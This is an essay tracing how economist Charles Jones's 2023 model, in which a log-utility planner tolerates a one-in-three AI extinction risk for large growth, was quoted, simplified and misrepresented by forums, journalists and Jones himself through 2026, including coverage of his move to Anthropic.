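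*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that governments haven't yet agreed on risk tolerances for AI either, and argues that AI companies and safety organisations have been setting their own in place of democratic debate. A newspaper that reported one economist's calculation as what "people would accept" would also be substituting a private figure for that debate.

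## How the figures were quoted from 2023 to May 2026

The one-in-three figure reached an online forum before it appeared in any working-paper series or journal. On 26 April 2023 Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, posted on LessWrong about Jones's first draft, copying the abstract and the four findings from its introduction. In the first finding Jones ties the 1-in-3 chance to log utility, and in the second he warns that the picture "changes sharply" at a curvature of 2 or more. Jones does not mention the yearly risk of 1% in any of the four.

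After reading the paper, Crawford added a comparison with computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the largest chance of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson said his own might be as high as 2%. Both numbers are tolerated risks, so the comparison avoids the usual confusion with p(doom). But the rewards differ, and Aaronson spoke only for himself.

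For a while the forum displayed an earlier version of the post, without the comparison or the table of break-even risks, until a reader asked where the table had gone. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that turns forum posts into audio, also recorded a short version, which included the abstract and all four findings but none of Crawford's later additions.

### Replies on LessWrong

Several commenters disliked the paper. One complained that its mathematics only formalized a point so vague that Jones could have made it just as well in words. The commenter argued that putting numbers on the coefficients adds nothing because so many of them are unknown or matters of opinion, such as whether extinction deserves a penalty beyond the loss of everyone's utility.

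The example is a good one. If extinction is more than two-thirds worse than Jones assumes, his one in three becomes zero. But the commenter misstated the result in words, saying that people with bounded utility don't care much about wonderful or terrible futures and so won't give up much to reach the first or avoid the second. In Jones's models, they care a great deal about avoiding terrible futures. A planner with a curvature of 2 would turn down a 55-fold rise in consumption to avoid a one-in-three risk of extinction. It would also be hard to work out without mathematics that halving the death rate justifies a risk of at least 25%, however high the curvature.

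Another commenter objected that Jones ignored digital minds and the vast future that extinction would destroy, and therefore overvalued risky options. By November 2023, Jones's list of findings included the effect of low discounting, which gives that future more weight. Low discounting reduces the break-even risk if AI only makes people richer, but raises it if AI also makes them live longer, so the objection holds only in the first case.

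### Economists and modellers, May 2023 to April 2024

Jones presented the paper to economists at Princeton in May 2023. The summary by Markus' Academy keeps log utility, the planner, the 40 years and the 55-fold gain. It adds that the result is "highly sensitive" to curvature and that the planner may refuse to use AI at all if the danger is too high. But it replaces the 10% growth and the 1% yearly risk with the phrase "a high-level parametrization", so a reader couldn't recalculate the figure or discover that Jones had made up one of the inputs.

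The Japanese economics blogger himaginary covered the NBER version in *AIジレンマ* (2023), within days of its release. The post gives Jones's four findings in English with a translation, then explains why consumption has to rise 55-fold under log utility but only 57% with a curvature of 2. It also includes the effect of longer lives and Jones's caveats about safety research and about treating extinction like separate deaths. It is one of the most complete accounts from these years, but it too omits the 1% yearly risk.

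Jones wrote that with log utility the models are "remarkably unconcerned with existential risk". The Japanese translation renders "unconcerned" with a word that normally means "unrelated", which suggests that the size of the danger doesn't affect the result. In fact, doubling the yearly risk reduces the tolerated risk to zero. Readers who know English can catch the mistake because the original is just above the translation.

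In March 2024 harsimony compared a tolerated risk with estimated risks, which is how such a figure could inform a decision. The tolerated risk was the 30% that Jones's richer model gives when AI makes consumption infinite and halves the death rate. The estimates came from a chart of published p(doom) figures, whose median harsimony put at 25%. Since 25% is less than 30%, harsimony asked whether the planner would be content to continue with AI as is.

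The answer depends almost entirely on the death rate. If AI brought infinite consumption but did not lengthen lives, the planner would tolerate only a 7% risk of extinction, far below 25%. At one point the post calls Jones's cutoffs the "maximum acceptable survival probability", but they are the maximum acceptable probability of extinction. Elsewhere harsimony describes them correctly.

Houlden, whom Jones had thanked in the working paper, wrote about it on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024. He hoped the paper's insights would be useful to effective altruists and thought they might influence policymakers. He explained that "optimal" was shorthand for what is best for a social planner who has a particular discount rate and gets to decide about AI. He presented the results for log utility alongside those for other curvatures and yearly risks, and warned that the model's simplicity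 makes it hard to apply the numbers to real decisions.

### The Stanford article and a shorter version of it

The figure reached a general audience on 29 May 2024, when Stanford GSB published an article by Dave Gilson for readers interested in business research. SIEPR, the university's economic policy institute, republished the article with a new subtitle and almost no other changes.

Gilson kept more of the conditions than anyone else who wrote for non-specialists. The article gives the 10% growth, the 1% annual chance of extinction, the 40 years, the gain of more than 50-fold and the use of log utility. It also reports that if the risk doubles, the best choice is never to run AI. Gilson wrote that Jones "cautions that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive". The wording is Gilson's, but it agrees with the paper, where Jones says he is not giving an exact answer.

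Midway through the piece, Gilson wrote that when Jones ran the numbers, "he found that people would accept a substantial chance" of AI ending humanity. That sentence is misleading because Jones had found what a planner with log utility would choose. Gilson had just described the log utility curve as "a common representation of consumer preferences", so a reader could easily conclude that Jones had measured what ordinary consumers want. The quotation from Jones that follows is more careful, since it specifies "people with log preferences in the simple model", but Jones also left out the planner and described people as willing to take the risk.

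Gilson gave no result for people who dislike risk more, except to remark that they would accept slower growth in exchange for more safety. A number appears only later, when Jones says that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk "from 4% to 25% or even more". The two figures don't come from a single calculation, because the 4% belongs to the simple model with a curvature of 2, and only the richer model includes mortality. Jones's rounding doesn't weaken his point in conversation, but it would be a mistake to quote the two numbers as a published result.

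The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a technology website's summary of Gilson's article, shortens the account a second time. In a little over 100 words, it keeps the 10% growth, the 1% yearly risk, the 40 years and the 50-fold gain, but omits log utility, the result for a doubled risk and Jones's caution. According to the summary, Jones's models show that people "might accept a one-in-three chance of AI-induced apocalypse" in return for incomes 50 times as high.

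This presents a result about one utility function as a claim about human beings. Changing "would" to "might" makes the sentence sound more cautious but still leaves out the assumption. The summary links to the full article and ends by asking whether we should gamble our future for prosperity, which leaves readers free to answer no. But someone who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect that slightly different preferences would cut the figure from one in three to 4%.

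### A very low figure in a pro-growth newsletter

Growiec and Prettner's paper produced a quotable figure at the other extreme. The first version is dated 11 March 2025, and a day later James Pethokoukis discussed it in *Faster, Please!*, a newsletter that argues for faster technological progress. In *The economics of AI apocalypse* (Pethokoukis, 2025), he wrote that if people are as averse to risk as research suggests, the acceptable risk of extinction is "less than one in a hundred thousand".

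The number is in the body of the newsletter, not in the headline, and the line beneath the headline is a question to readers about their own p(doom). Pethokoukis first quotes estimates of the risk, which run from 0% for Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, with the heads of several AI companies at about 10–25%. He then introduces the acceptable risk as a separate quantity, and he distinguishes the two more clearly than most writers on the subject.

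Pethokoukis kept the condition about risk aversion but presented it as settled by research. The one-in-100,000 figure corresponds to a curvature of 2. At a curvature of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner prefer in the 2026 version of their paper, the break-even risk is 0.28%, nearly 300 times as high. Pethokoukis also omitted the assumption that most affects the result, the extremely high value their formula places on a year of life.

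He also reported that even much less cautious people would give up over 90% of consumption to prevent extinction. He didn't give the growth rate, so readers would picture permanent poverty. With the growth rate in the 2026 version, a similar sacrifice amounts to a delay of about seven years.

Pethokoukis quoted the low figure to argue against it. He took the paper as a sign that some people who talk about pauses and guardrails really want to end AI development altogether, though he called this his own interpretation. A break-even risk is weak evidence for that, because Growiec and Prettner calculated what a planner would choose under stated assumptions. His better objection was that the conclusions depend on unprovable assumptions about risk and the value of the future, and that small changes to those assumptions produce different recommendations. He also thought the paper was too dismissive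 of dangers that AI might help reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Pethokoukis wanted AI to advance quickly, and Jones's high tolerated risk of one in three would have illustrated his first objection to Growiec and Prettner's low one. But he cited Jones only in favour of spending on safety, using the paper that gives figures of 1%, 8% and 16% of GDP. He concluded that the most practical use of Growiec and Prettner's work was to support some increase in safety research.

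### Jones's own talks

Jones continued to lecture on the paper in 2025. The Adam Smith Society, a network for business students and professionals, announced his February talk at Stanford with a notice that described the growth and the danger but gave no number. In August, Jones wrote "Willing to take a 33% risk!" on a slide for economists at an NBER conference.

The sentence has no subject, but Jones asks "What risk are you willing to take" on the previous slide, so the natural reading is that "you" would take it. He puts the label "Log utility" before the sentence, explains in the next line that the acceptable risk "plummets to 2% or less" at higher curvature, and heads the question "A Thought Experiment". However, the yearly risk has become a one-time chance, and the 40 years and the 55-fold gain are missing.

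At the San Francisco Fed in September, Jones supplied much of what the slide lacked. He described the model as a toy, said the result had taught him "I'm not log utility at all", and rejected the one-in-three gamble for himself. That rejection can also mislead when quoted alone, because it applied to a gamble for faster growth. A few minutes later he turned to AI that halves the death rate, and his answer changed a great deal: "now even my preferences say maybe I should be a 25% chance".

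Jones showed the slide again in October 2025, to the board of the Public Affairs Council, an association for people who manage organisations' relations with government and the public. Anyone who found the slides afterwards would see the exclamation mark without hearing Jones disown the gamble. They could also confuse two different thirds, because the same presentation recommends spending "1/3 of 1% of US GDP", or $100 billion, on reducing the risks of AI.

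In these talks, Jones presented the 33% as a step towards an argument for more caution. He argued that society spends far too little on AI safety, and in San Francisco he proposed taxing AI chips, perhaps at ten times their price, to slow development and pay for safety research. Quoting only the slide with the 33% would give almost the opposite impression of his position.

The table compares the main uses of the one-in-three figure up to the end of 2025.

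| Use | Log utility | Lower at higher curvature | Yearly risk of 1% | Zero if the risk doubles | Gain for survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, list of findings in the working paper | Yes | Yes | No | No | "Large consumption gains" |
| Markus’ Academy | Yes | Yes | No | In general terms | 55-fold |
| himaginary | Yes | Yes | No | No | 55-fold |
| Stanford GSB | Yes | In general terms | Yes | Yes | 50-fold |
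| The Digital Speaker | No | No | Yes | No | 50-fold |
| Jones, slides | Yes | Yes | One-time risk instead | No | 10% growth |
| Jones, San Francisco Fed | Yes | Yes | One-time risk instead | No | 10% growth |

Much of the simplification began with Jones and Stanford. Jones left the yearly risk out of his list of findings, so people who copied the list omitted it through no fault of their own. He also replaced the yearly risk with a one-time chance, and the planner with "people" and "you". Gilson's otherwise careful article simplified the claim further with the phrase "people would accept".

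Every version by Jones or Stanford names log utility and gives some indication that the figure falls under other assumptions. Only The Digital Speaker, an outside source, left out both, and this was the most damaging omission. The phrase "log utility" means little to most people, so an editor was always likely to cut it first. Jones and Gilson could have made it harder to cut by explaining that the figure assumes each doubling of income adds the same wellbeing, however rich people already are.

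Jones's February 2026 slides still include the "1/3 of 1%" figure but not the 33% figure. The abstract of Jones's 2026 essay gives no figure for tolerable risk.

### Andrew Leigh's Giblin Lecture

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, gave the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026. He wanted economists to take human extinction seriously as a subject, and argued that markets and governments reward dangerous capabilities more than safeguards. The Australian Treasury published the full text as *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

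Leigh cited Jones's 2024 paper twice, both times as an example of work that treats AI as a dilemma between growth and risk. He never gave the one-in-three figure or any other tolerated risk. He also cited Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that a representative person would sometimes prefer not to develop transformative AI, again without a number. The extinction figures in his lecture are all estimated risks. They include the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six for the coming century, and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

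The numbers Leigh took from Jones concern spending. He reported that spending 1% of GDP a year is justified in some versions of the model even if future generations count for nothing, and that the figure is "above 8 per cent" in Jones's baseline selfish calibration. The 8% is the average over Jones's simulations, whereas the single baseline case gives 15.8%, so anyone who repeats Leigh's description should say which they mean. Leigh was more careful in his comparison with Covid-19, writing that *if* it made sense to spend around 4% of GDP during the pandemic, large spending on existential risk should not seem fanciful.

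The spending results were the obvious ones to cite in an argument about underinvestment, but a figure for tolerable risk would have supported more precisely his claim that doubling GDP is a "much less impressive bargain" than it looks if the risk of extinction doubles too. In Jones's model with log utility, doubling consumption is worth doubling a one-time extinction risk only if that risk starts below about 9%. With a curvature of 2, the threshold is about 7%. Ord's one in six is above both thresholds, so the planner would refuse to double it to one in three.

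Leigh also argued against applying the usual discount rates of 3–5% to human survival. He noted that at 5%, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive today. Accepting Leigh's argument wouldn't change the one-in-three figure in Jones's simple model. In Houlden's version, however, a discount rate of 1% reduces the tolerated risk to zero even with log utility.

### Advocates of faster and slower AI

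Advocates of faster AI development rarely used the one-in-three figure in these three years, although it seems to support their case. In a footnote to the March 2024 post, harsimony remarked that effective accelerationists ("e/accs"), who want AI to advance as fast as possible, could make this kind of argument if they were more reasonable. harsimony wondered whether it was wrong to give them a better argument than their own, and decided that explicit models generally improve a debate.

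Campaigners for slower AI development also made little use of the figure before June 2026. They could have used it to show how much danger a standard economic formula can justify, but the safety-minded writers who discussed it, such as Houlden, mostly wanted to test or extend the model.

The accelerationists' belief that the danger is small helps explain their silence. Pethokoukis quotes a 2023 post by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero does not need to show that a large risk would be tolerable. To use Jones's figure, they would first have to grant, at least for the sake of argument, a 1% chance of extinction in every year of AI use. An opponent could then answer that under the same model, the best choice at 2% is to shut AI down.

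## How the figure was quoted after Jones joined Anthropic

The one-in-three figure became news when its author, Jones, announced that he would take leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, the AI company's in-house think tank, from 30 June 2026. On 25 June Andrea Miotti (2026), of the campaign group ControlAI, introduced him on X as the "economist who'll be joining Anthropic" and quoted in full the sentence from *The A.I. Dilemma* that gives the figure. A digest that uses a language model to rank posts for substance placed Miotti's post 57th that day.

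Miotti copied the sentence exactly, including "with log utility", the two-in-three chance of survival and the 55-fold gain. Jones had written it three years earlier, as a Stanford professor, but the text of the post gives no title or year, so a reader would probably think he had just said it as he joined Anthropic.

The post omits the paper's preceding sentence, which gives a hypothetical yearly risk of 1%, so readers may take the one-in-three figure for a finding about real AI systems. The post's introduction could also lead readers to conclude that Anthropic shares Jones's view or hired him because of it. Miotti did not claim either of these things, and the quotation is not evidence for them.

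### From a quotation to an opinion

The Financial Times ran an item on Jones's research, and the technology news site Futurism published an article about his appointment. Both are known here only through later reports in other languages, so it is unclear which of the mistakes in those reports came from the English originals.

On 1 July, the Ukrainian outlet Focus published an account in Russian, crediting Futurism. Its title, *«Приемлемая» 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей* (Kovalenko, 2026), puts the word "acceptable" in quotation marks. Ksenia Kovalenko quoted more of the paper than Miotti had, adding the sentence with the 1% yearly risk, the 40 years and the 67% chance of survival, from which a careful reader could calculate the total risk.

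The Russian translation says "we will face" the yearly risk, so outside the paper this invented input reads like Jones's forecast. It also gives the one-in-three chance as "1 к 3", which strictly means odds of one to three, or 25%. The 33% in the title makes the intended chance clear, but it doesn't show that the yearly risk is an invented input.

Kovalenko then summed up the quotation, writing that "in other words", "Johnson" (a slip for Jones) considers a 33% chance of humanity's death acceptable because AI could bring an economic boom. Jones had used the same phrase to restate a calculation, leaving out the yearly risk. Kovalenko's summary presented the calculation as Jones's belief and left out the assumption of log utility and the size of the gain. But Jones had said in San Francisco in September 2025 that he would never take such a gamble for faster growth.

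According to Kovalenko, Jones's view would suit Anthropic perfectly, because the company uses public worry about AI to claim moral superiority over its competitors. The argument is hard to follow, because someone comfortable with a 33% risk of extinction would be an odd recruit for a company that wanted to look worried about it. Even so, a reader would conclude that Anthropic had hired a man known for "extremely controversial statements" to defend the risk, but the article gives no evidence of that.

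Kovalenko also quoted an objection from social media that a poker player can make good decisions, lose today and still win over many games, whereas humanity can go extinct only once. Humanity can't average the result over many attempts, but Jones's planner is much more cautious than a player who maximizes winnings. A planner who maximized expected consumption would accept a 98% risk of extinction for a 55-fold gain, compared with 40% under log utility and 14% with a curvature of 2. Economists usually defend expected utility as a way of making consistent choices, which doesn't require repetition. A critic can reject that defence for extinction, but the poker comparison alone doesn't refute it.

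The Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru compressed the story further in its headline, *Экономист Anthropic назвал "оптимальным" риск исчезновения человечества ради сверхразумного ИИ* ("Anthropic economist called the risk of humanity's disappearance for the sake of superintelligent AI 'optimal'"). The headline omits the size of the risk and wrongly presents superintelligent AI as the goal. Jones's planner risks extinction to make people richer, and would gain nothing from a superintelligence that left living standards unchanged.

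"Optimal" also changes meaning in the headline, where it seems to describe the danger itself, as though some extinction risk were desirable. Readers would assume that Jones made the statement as an Anthropic employee, perhaps on the company's behalf. PlayGround.ru gives a fairer summary, identifying him as a Stanford professor who had recently joined Anthropic and saying that the attention followed the Financial Times item about his research.

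The table compares what each version kept.

| Version | Log utility | Yearly risk of 1% | Gain for survivors | Zero if the risk doubles | Age of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Yes | No | 55-fold | No | Not given |
| Kovalenko, quotations from Jones | Yes | Yes | 55-fold | No | "Not long ago" |
| Kovalenko, own summary | No | No | "Economic boom" | No | Not given |
| PlayGround.ru, headline | No | No | Superintelligent AI | No | Not given |

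Kovalenko's readers had almost everything they needed to check the summary, but few people will work through an exponential in a news story. They are more likely to remember the sentence about what Jones believes.

### What the coverage left out

Jones discussed the result publicly long before Anthropic hired him, including in his 2023 lecture for Markus' Academy. His Stanford University page lists the paper with its date, slides and a video, so a reporter could have quickly checked the date. A phrase such as "Anthropic's economist called" implies that he made the statement after taking the job.

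In the next paragraph of the paper, the planner shuts AI down at once if the yearly risk is 2%. Miotti could have quoted that result just as accurately under the same introduction, and readers would have learned that Anthropic was hiring an economist who had written that it can be optimal to stop using AI immediately. The model gives both answers, depending on a number its author invented, so neither quotation alone represents it fairly.

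The coverage also did not mention Jones's views on policy. In January 2026 he had told Gilson that spending to reduce AI risk should be at least 1% of American GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year. That view is hard to reconcile with the picture of him as comfortable with extinction.

Jones chose growth of 10% a year for the 2023 model. In the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he describes one scenario in which growth might eventually exceed 10% and another in which AI merely keeps it near 2%. He expects the future to fall between the two, and thinks growth could pass 5% if AI eventually automates nearly every task. At 5% growth, the planner in the simple model would refuse a yearly risk of 1%. Someone who quotes the 55-fold gain as Jones's current expectation is therefore relying on a growth rate that he has since treated as one end of a wide range.

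### The critics' case

Miotti, a campaigner, quoted Jones's sentence about ending human existence accurately and in full, and did nothing dishonest. Jones, the economist who wrote it, is partly responsible for how easily it spreads, because he had simplified the result himself in his talks and had to expect people to quote such a striking sentence.

The public also has good reason to care who employs its author. In July, Tiku (2026) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google had hired Alexander Imas, and Anthropic had hired Jones and Anton Korinek, since May. All three are leading economics professors who would help produce research for decision-makers in government and business. That same month, Jones was appointed to a Federal Reserve task force on AI, where Anthropic said he serves as an independent expert. It is reasonable to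 ask how someone in these roles weighs growth against catastrophe.

Critics could also cite Jones's equations, which imply that people who expect larger gains should accept larger risks. People who own part of a successful AI company could expect to gain more than the public, so they might rationally accept a risk that everyone else would refuse. Tiku notes that academics who join these companies may receive stock options, though the article doesn't give the terms of Jones's job. The model's planner avoids this conflict only because it counts everyone's gains equally.

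Several of the people Tiku interviewed worried about what company researchers can publish. Brad Carson, who chairs a political committee backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, compared their position to that of a climate researcher at Exxon. He said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new tech employers would not let them publish. He declined to name the firms, so the allegation, though serious, doesn't show that Anthropic has suppressed anything.

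Molly Kinder, who leads an organisation that studies AI's effects on workers, was more hopeful. She was confident that the new recruits would push their companies to release more data, but thought the public would lose something if they could no longer speak freely. That September, one of the recruits, Imas, published an essay with Moll on double-digit growth, in which they disagreed with Amodei and with the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. They labelled the essay as their personal views. It is mildly reassuring about the recruits' freedom to speak, although Imas works for Google and would find it harder to contradict his own company than a rival.

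A critic could report the hiring without quoting the figure misleadingly, for example by writing: "Anthropic has hired the economist who showed in 2023 that a common formula for wellbeing can justify a one-in-three risk of extinction, and that doubling one made-up input cuts the figure to zero." The hiring would remain the news, and readers could still ask what Jones will do at the company.

### The disclosure, and how economists responded

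Jones disclosed his new job alongside the article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. According to a Chinese translation published in August by the business news site Huxiu (2026), Anthropic contacted him about joining after the article was finished and in proofs. From 30 June he would be on leave from Stanford and the NBER and working as a paid employee of Anthropic.

Authors normally make only small corrections at the proof stage, so on this account the job offer came too late to shape the argument. The working paper supports this, since Jones had already made his argument about weak links in its abstract. Although the disclosure concerns the 2026 article, it also makes it very unlikely that the prospect of this job influenced a result he first circulated in April 2023.

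Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, raised a subtler worry with Tiku. He thinks that merely knowing AI companies are hiring can narrow what academics study and recommend, before any company contacts them. The date can't rule that out, but the article's content gives some evidence against it in Jones's case. Jones does use Anthropic's material, including the company's report that its model Claude Opus 4.5 outscored every earlier human candidate on a recruitment test for software engineers. But his main conclusion is that the economic gains will probably arrive slowly, which is less flattering to AI companies than their own forecasts.

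Jones's page at Stanford carries no reply from him or Anthropic to the one-in-three quotation, and Tiku's article in the *Post* doesn't mention the figure. The article describes Jones, Imas and Korinek as having published research on the potential economic benefits of highly advanced AI, but it leaves out that half of Jones's best-known paper on the subject is about the dangers. Readers who saw only the June posts would think Jones had dismissed those dangers.

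Economists who discussed Jones that summer were more interested in growth. The managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* reviewed the new article on the blog Conversable Economist (2026) on 7 August, admitting to an "intellectual conflict of interest" in praising something the journal had published. The editor explained why AI may add only modestly to growth for a decade or two. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, but raises GDP by only 19%.

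The post doesn't mention the extinction figure, but its last paragraph is relevant to it. The editor suggests that people who doubt whether AI is worth the disruption for the sake of growth might feel differently if it gave them several more decades of healthy life. Jones's richer model supports this. Suppose AI left growth at 2% but raised life expectancy from 100 to 130 years. With a curvature of 2, the break-even risk would be 12%, compared with 4.9% for AI that raised growth to 10% and did nothing for health. The June coverage focused on wealth and didn't mention longer life, the benefit that justifies the most risk in Jones's work.

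### September 2026

The argument about Anthropic and extinction resumed on a much larger scale on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views. Hubinger backed Coxon and gave his own estimate of the risk as over 10% within a decade.

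Calling something a gamble raises the question of what odds are worth taking for what prize, which Jones's models address. The press instead quoted estimates of the risk itself. Axios set Hubinger's estimate beside Hinton's 10–20%, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20% and Amodei's 25% from 2025, which covered things going very badly, not only extinction. Axios also reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public-relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Kovalenko had made the fear-marketing charge in July.

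There is no evidence that Anthropic uses Jones's model to make decisions. His 33% is the tolerable risk only for a 55-fold gain under log utility, and at a curvature of 2 the planner would refuse a 25% risk for the same gain. Someone who remembered the June coverage could easily compare the 33% with the 25% risk estimated by Anthropic's chief executive and wrongly conclude that the company had decided the risk was worth taking.

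The day after Hubinger's post, Anthropic released the economic scenarios for 2030 that Korinek, Jones and colleagues had worked on. Nolan (2026) covered them in a Fortune newsletter, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* complained that the scenarios left out a fourth future, in which everybody dies, and joked that extinction would "probably result in some economic shrinkage". It also noted that, at the extreme end, the model projects an economy 50% larger than today's with unemployment of nearly 30%.

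Gizmodo didn't mention Jones, although he had co-written the new model and had written the best-known economic paper on extinction, the outcome the model left out. Mentioning him would have sharpened the criticism, but it would also have made it harder to suggest that Anthropic's economists had never thought about extinction.

A model of jobs and wages can reasonably leave out futures in which people don't survive. Most economic forecasts do, and Hubinger's ten-year estimate extends well past 2030. But leaving out extinction risk becomes a problem when policymakers use the scenarios to decide how fast they want AI to develop. If growth and danger come from the same systems, as Jones argued in 2023, the scenario with the most growth also has the highest extinction risk, so omitting that risk makes the scenario look better than it should relative to the others.

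By a rough estimate from Jones's formulas, a one-time extinction risk of about 6% would cancel out the benefit of a permanent 50% rise in consumption under log utility, or 5% with a curvature of 2. The threshold would be lower if the gains went mainly to people who were already rich, as they might with unemployment near 30%. Gizmodo's joke points to a real gap, since a reader who thought the extreme scenario carried a risk as high as Hubinger's 10% should prefer today's economy to one 50% larger.

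In October the one-in-three figure appeared again, this time as Turner's estimate of the extinction risk. Turner had worked at Google DeepMind and Jones was now at Anthropic, so a headline about an AI company insider and a one-in-three risk of extinction could refer to either man.
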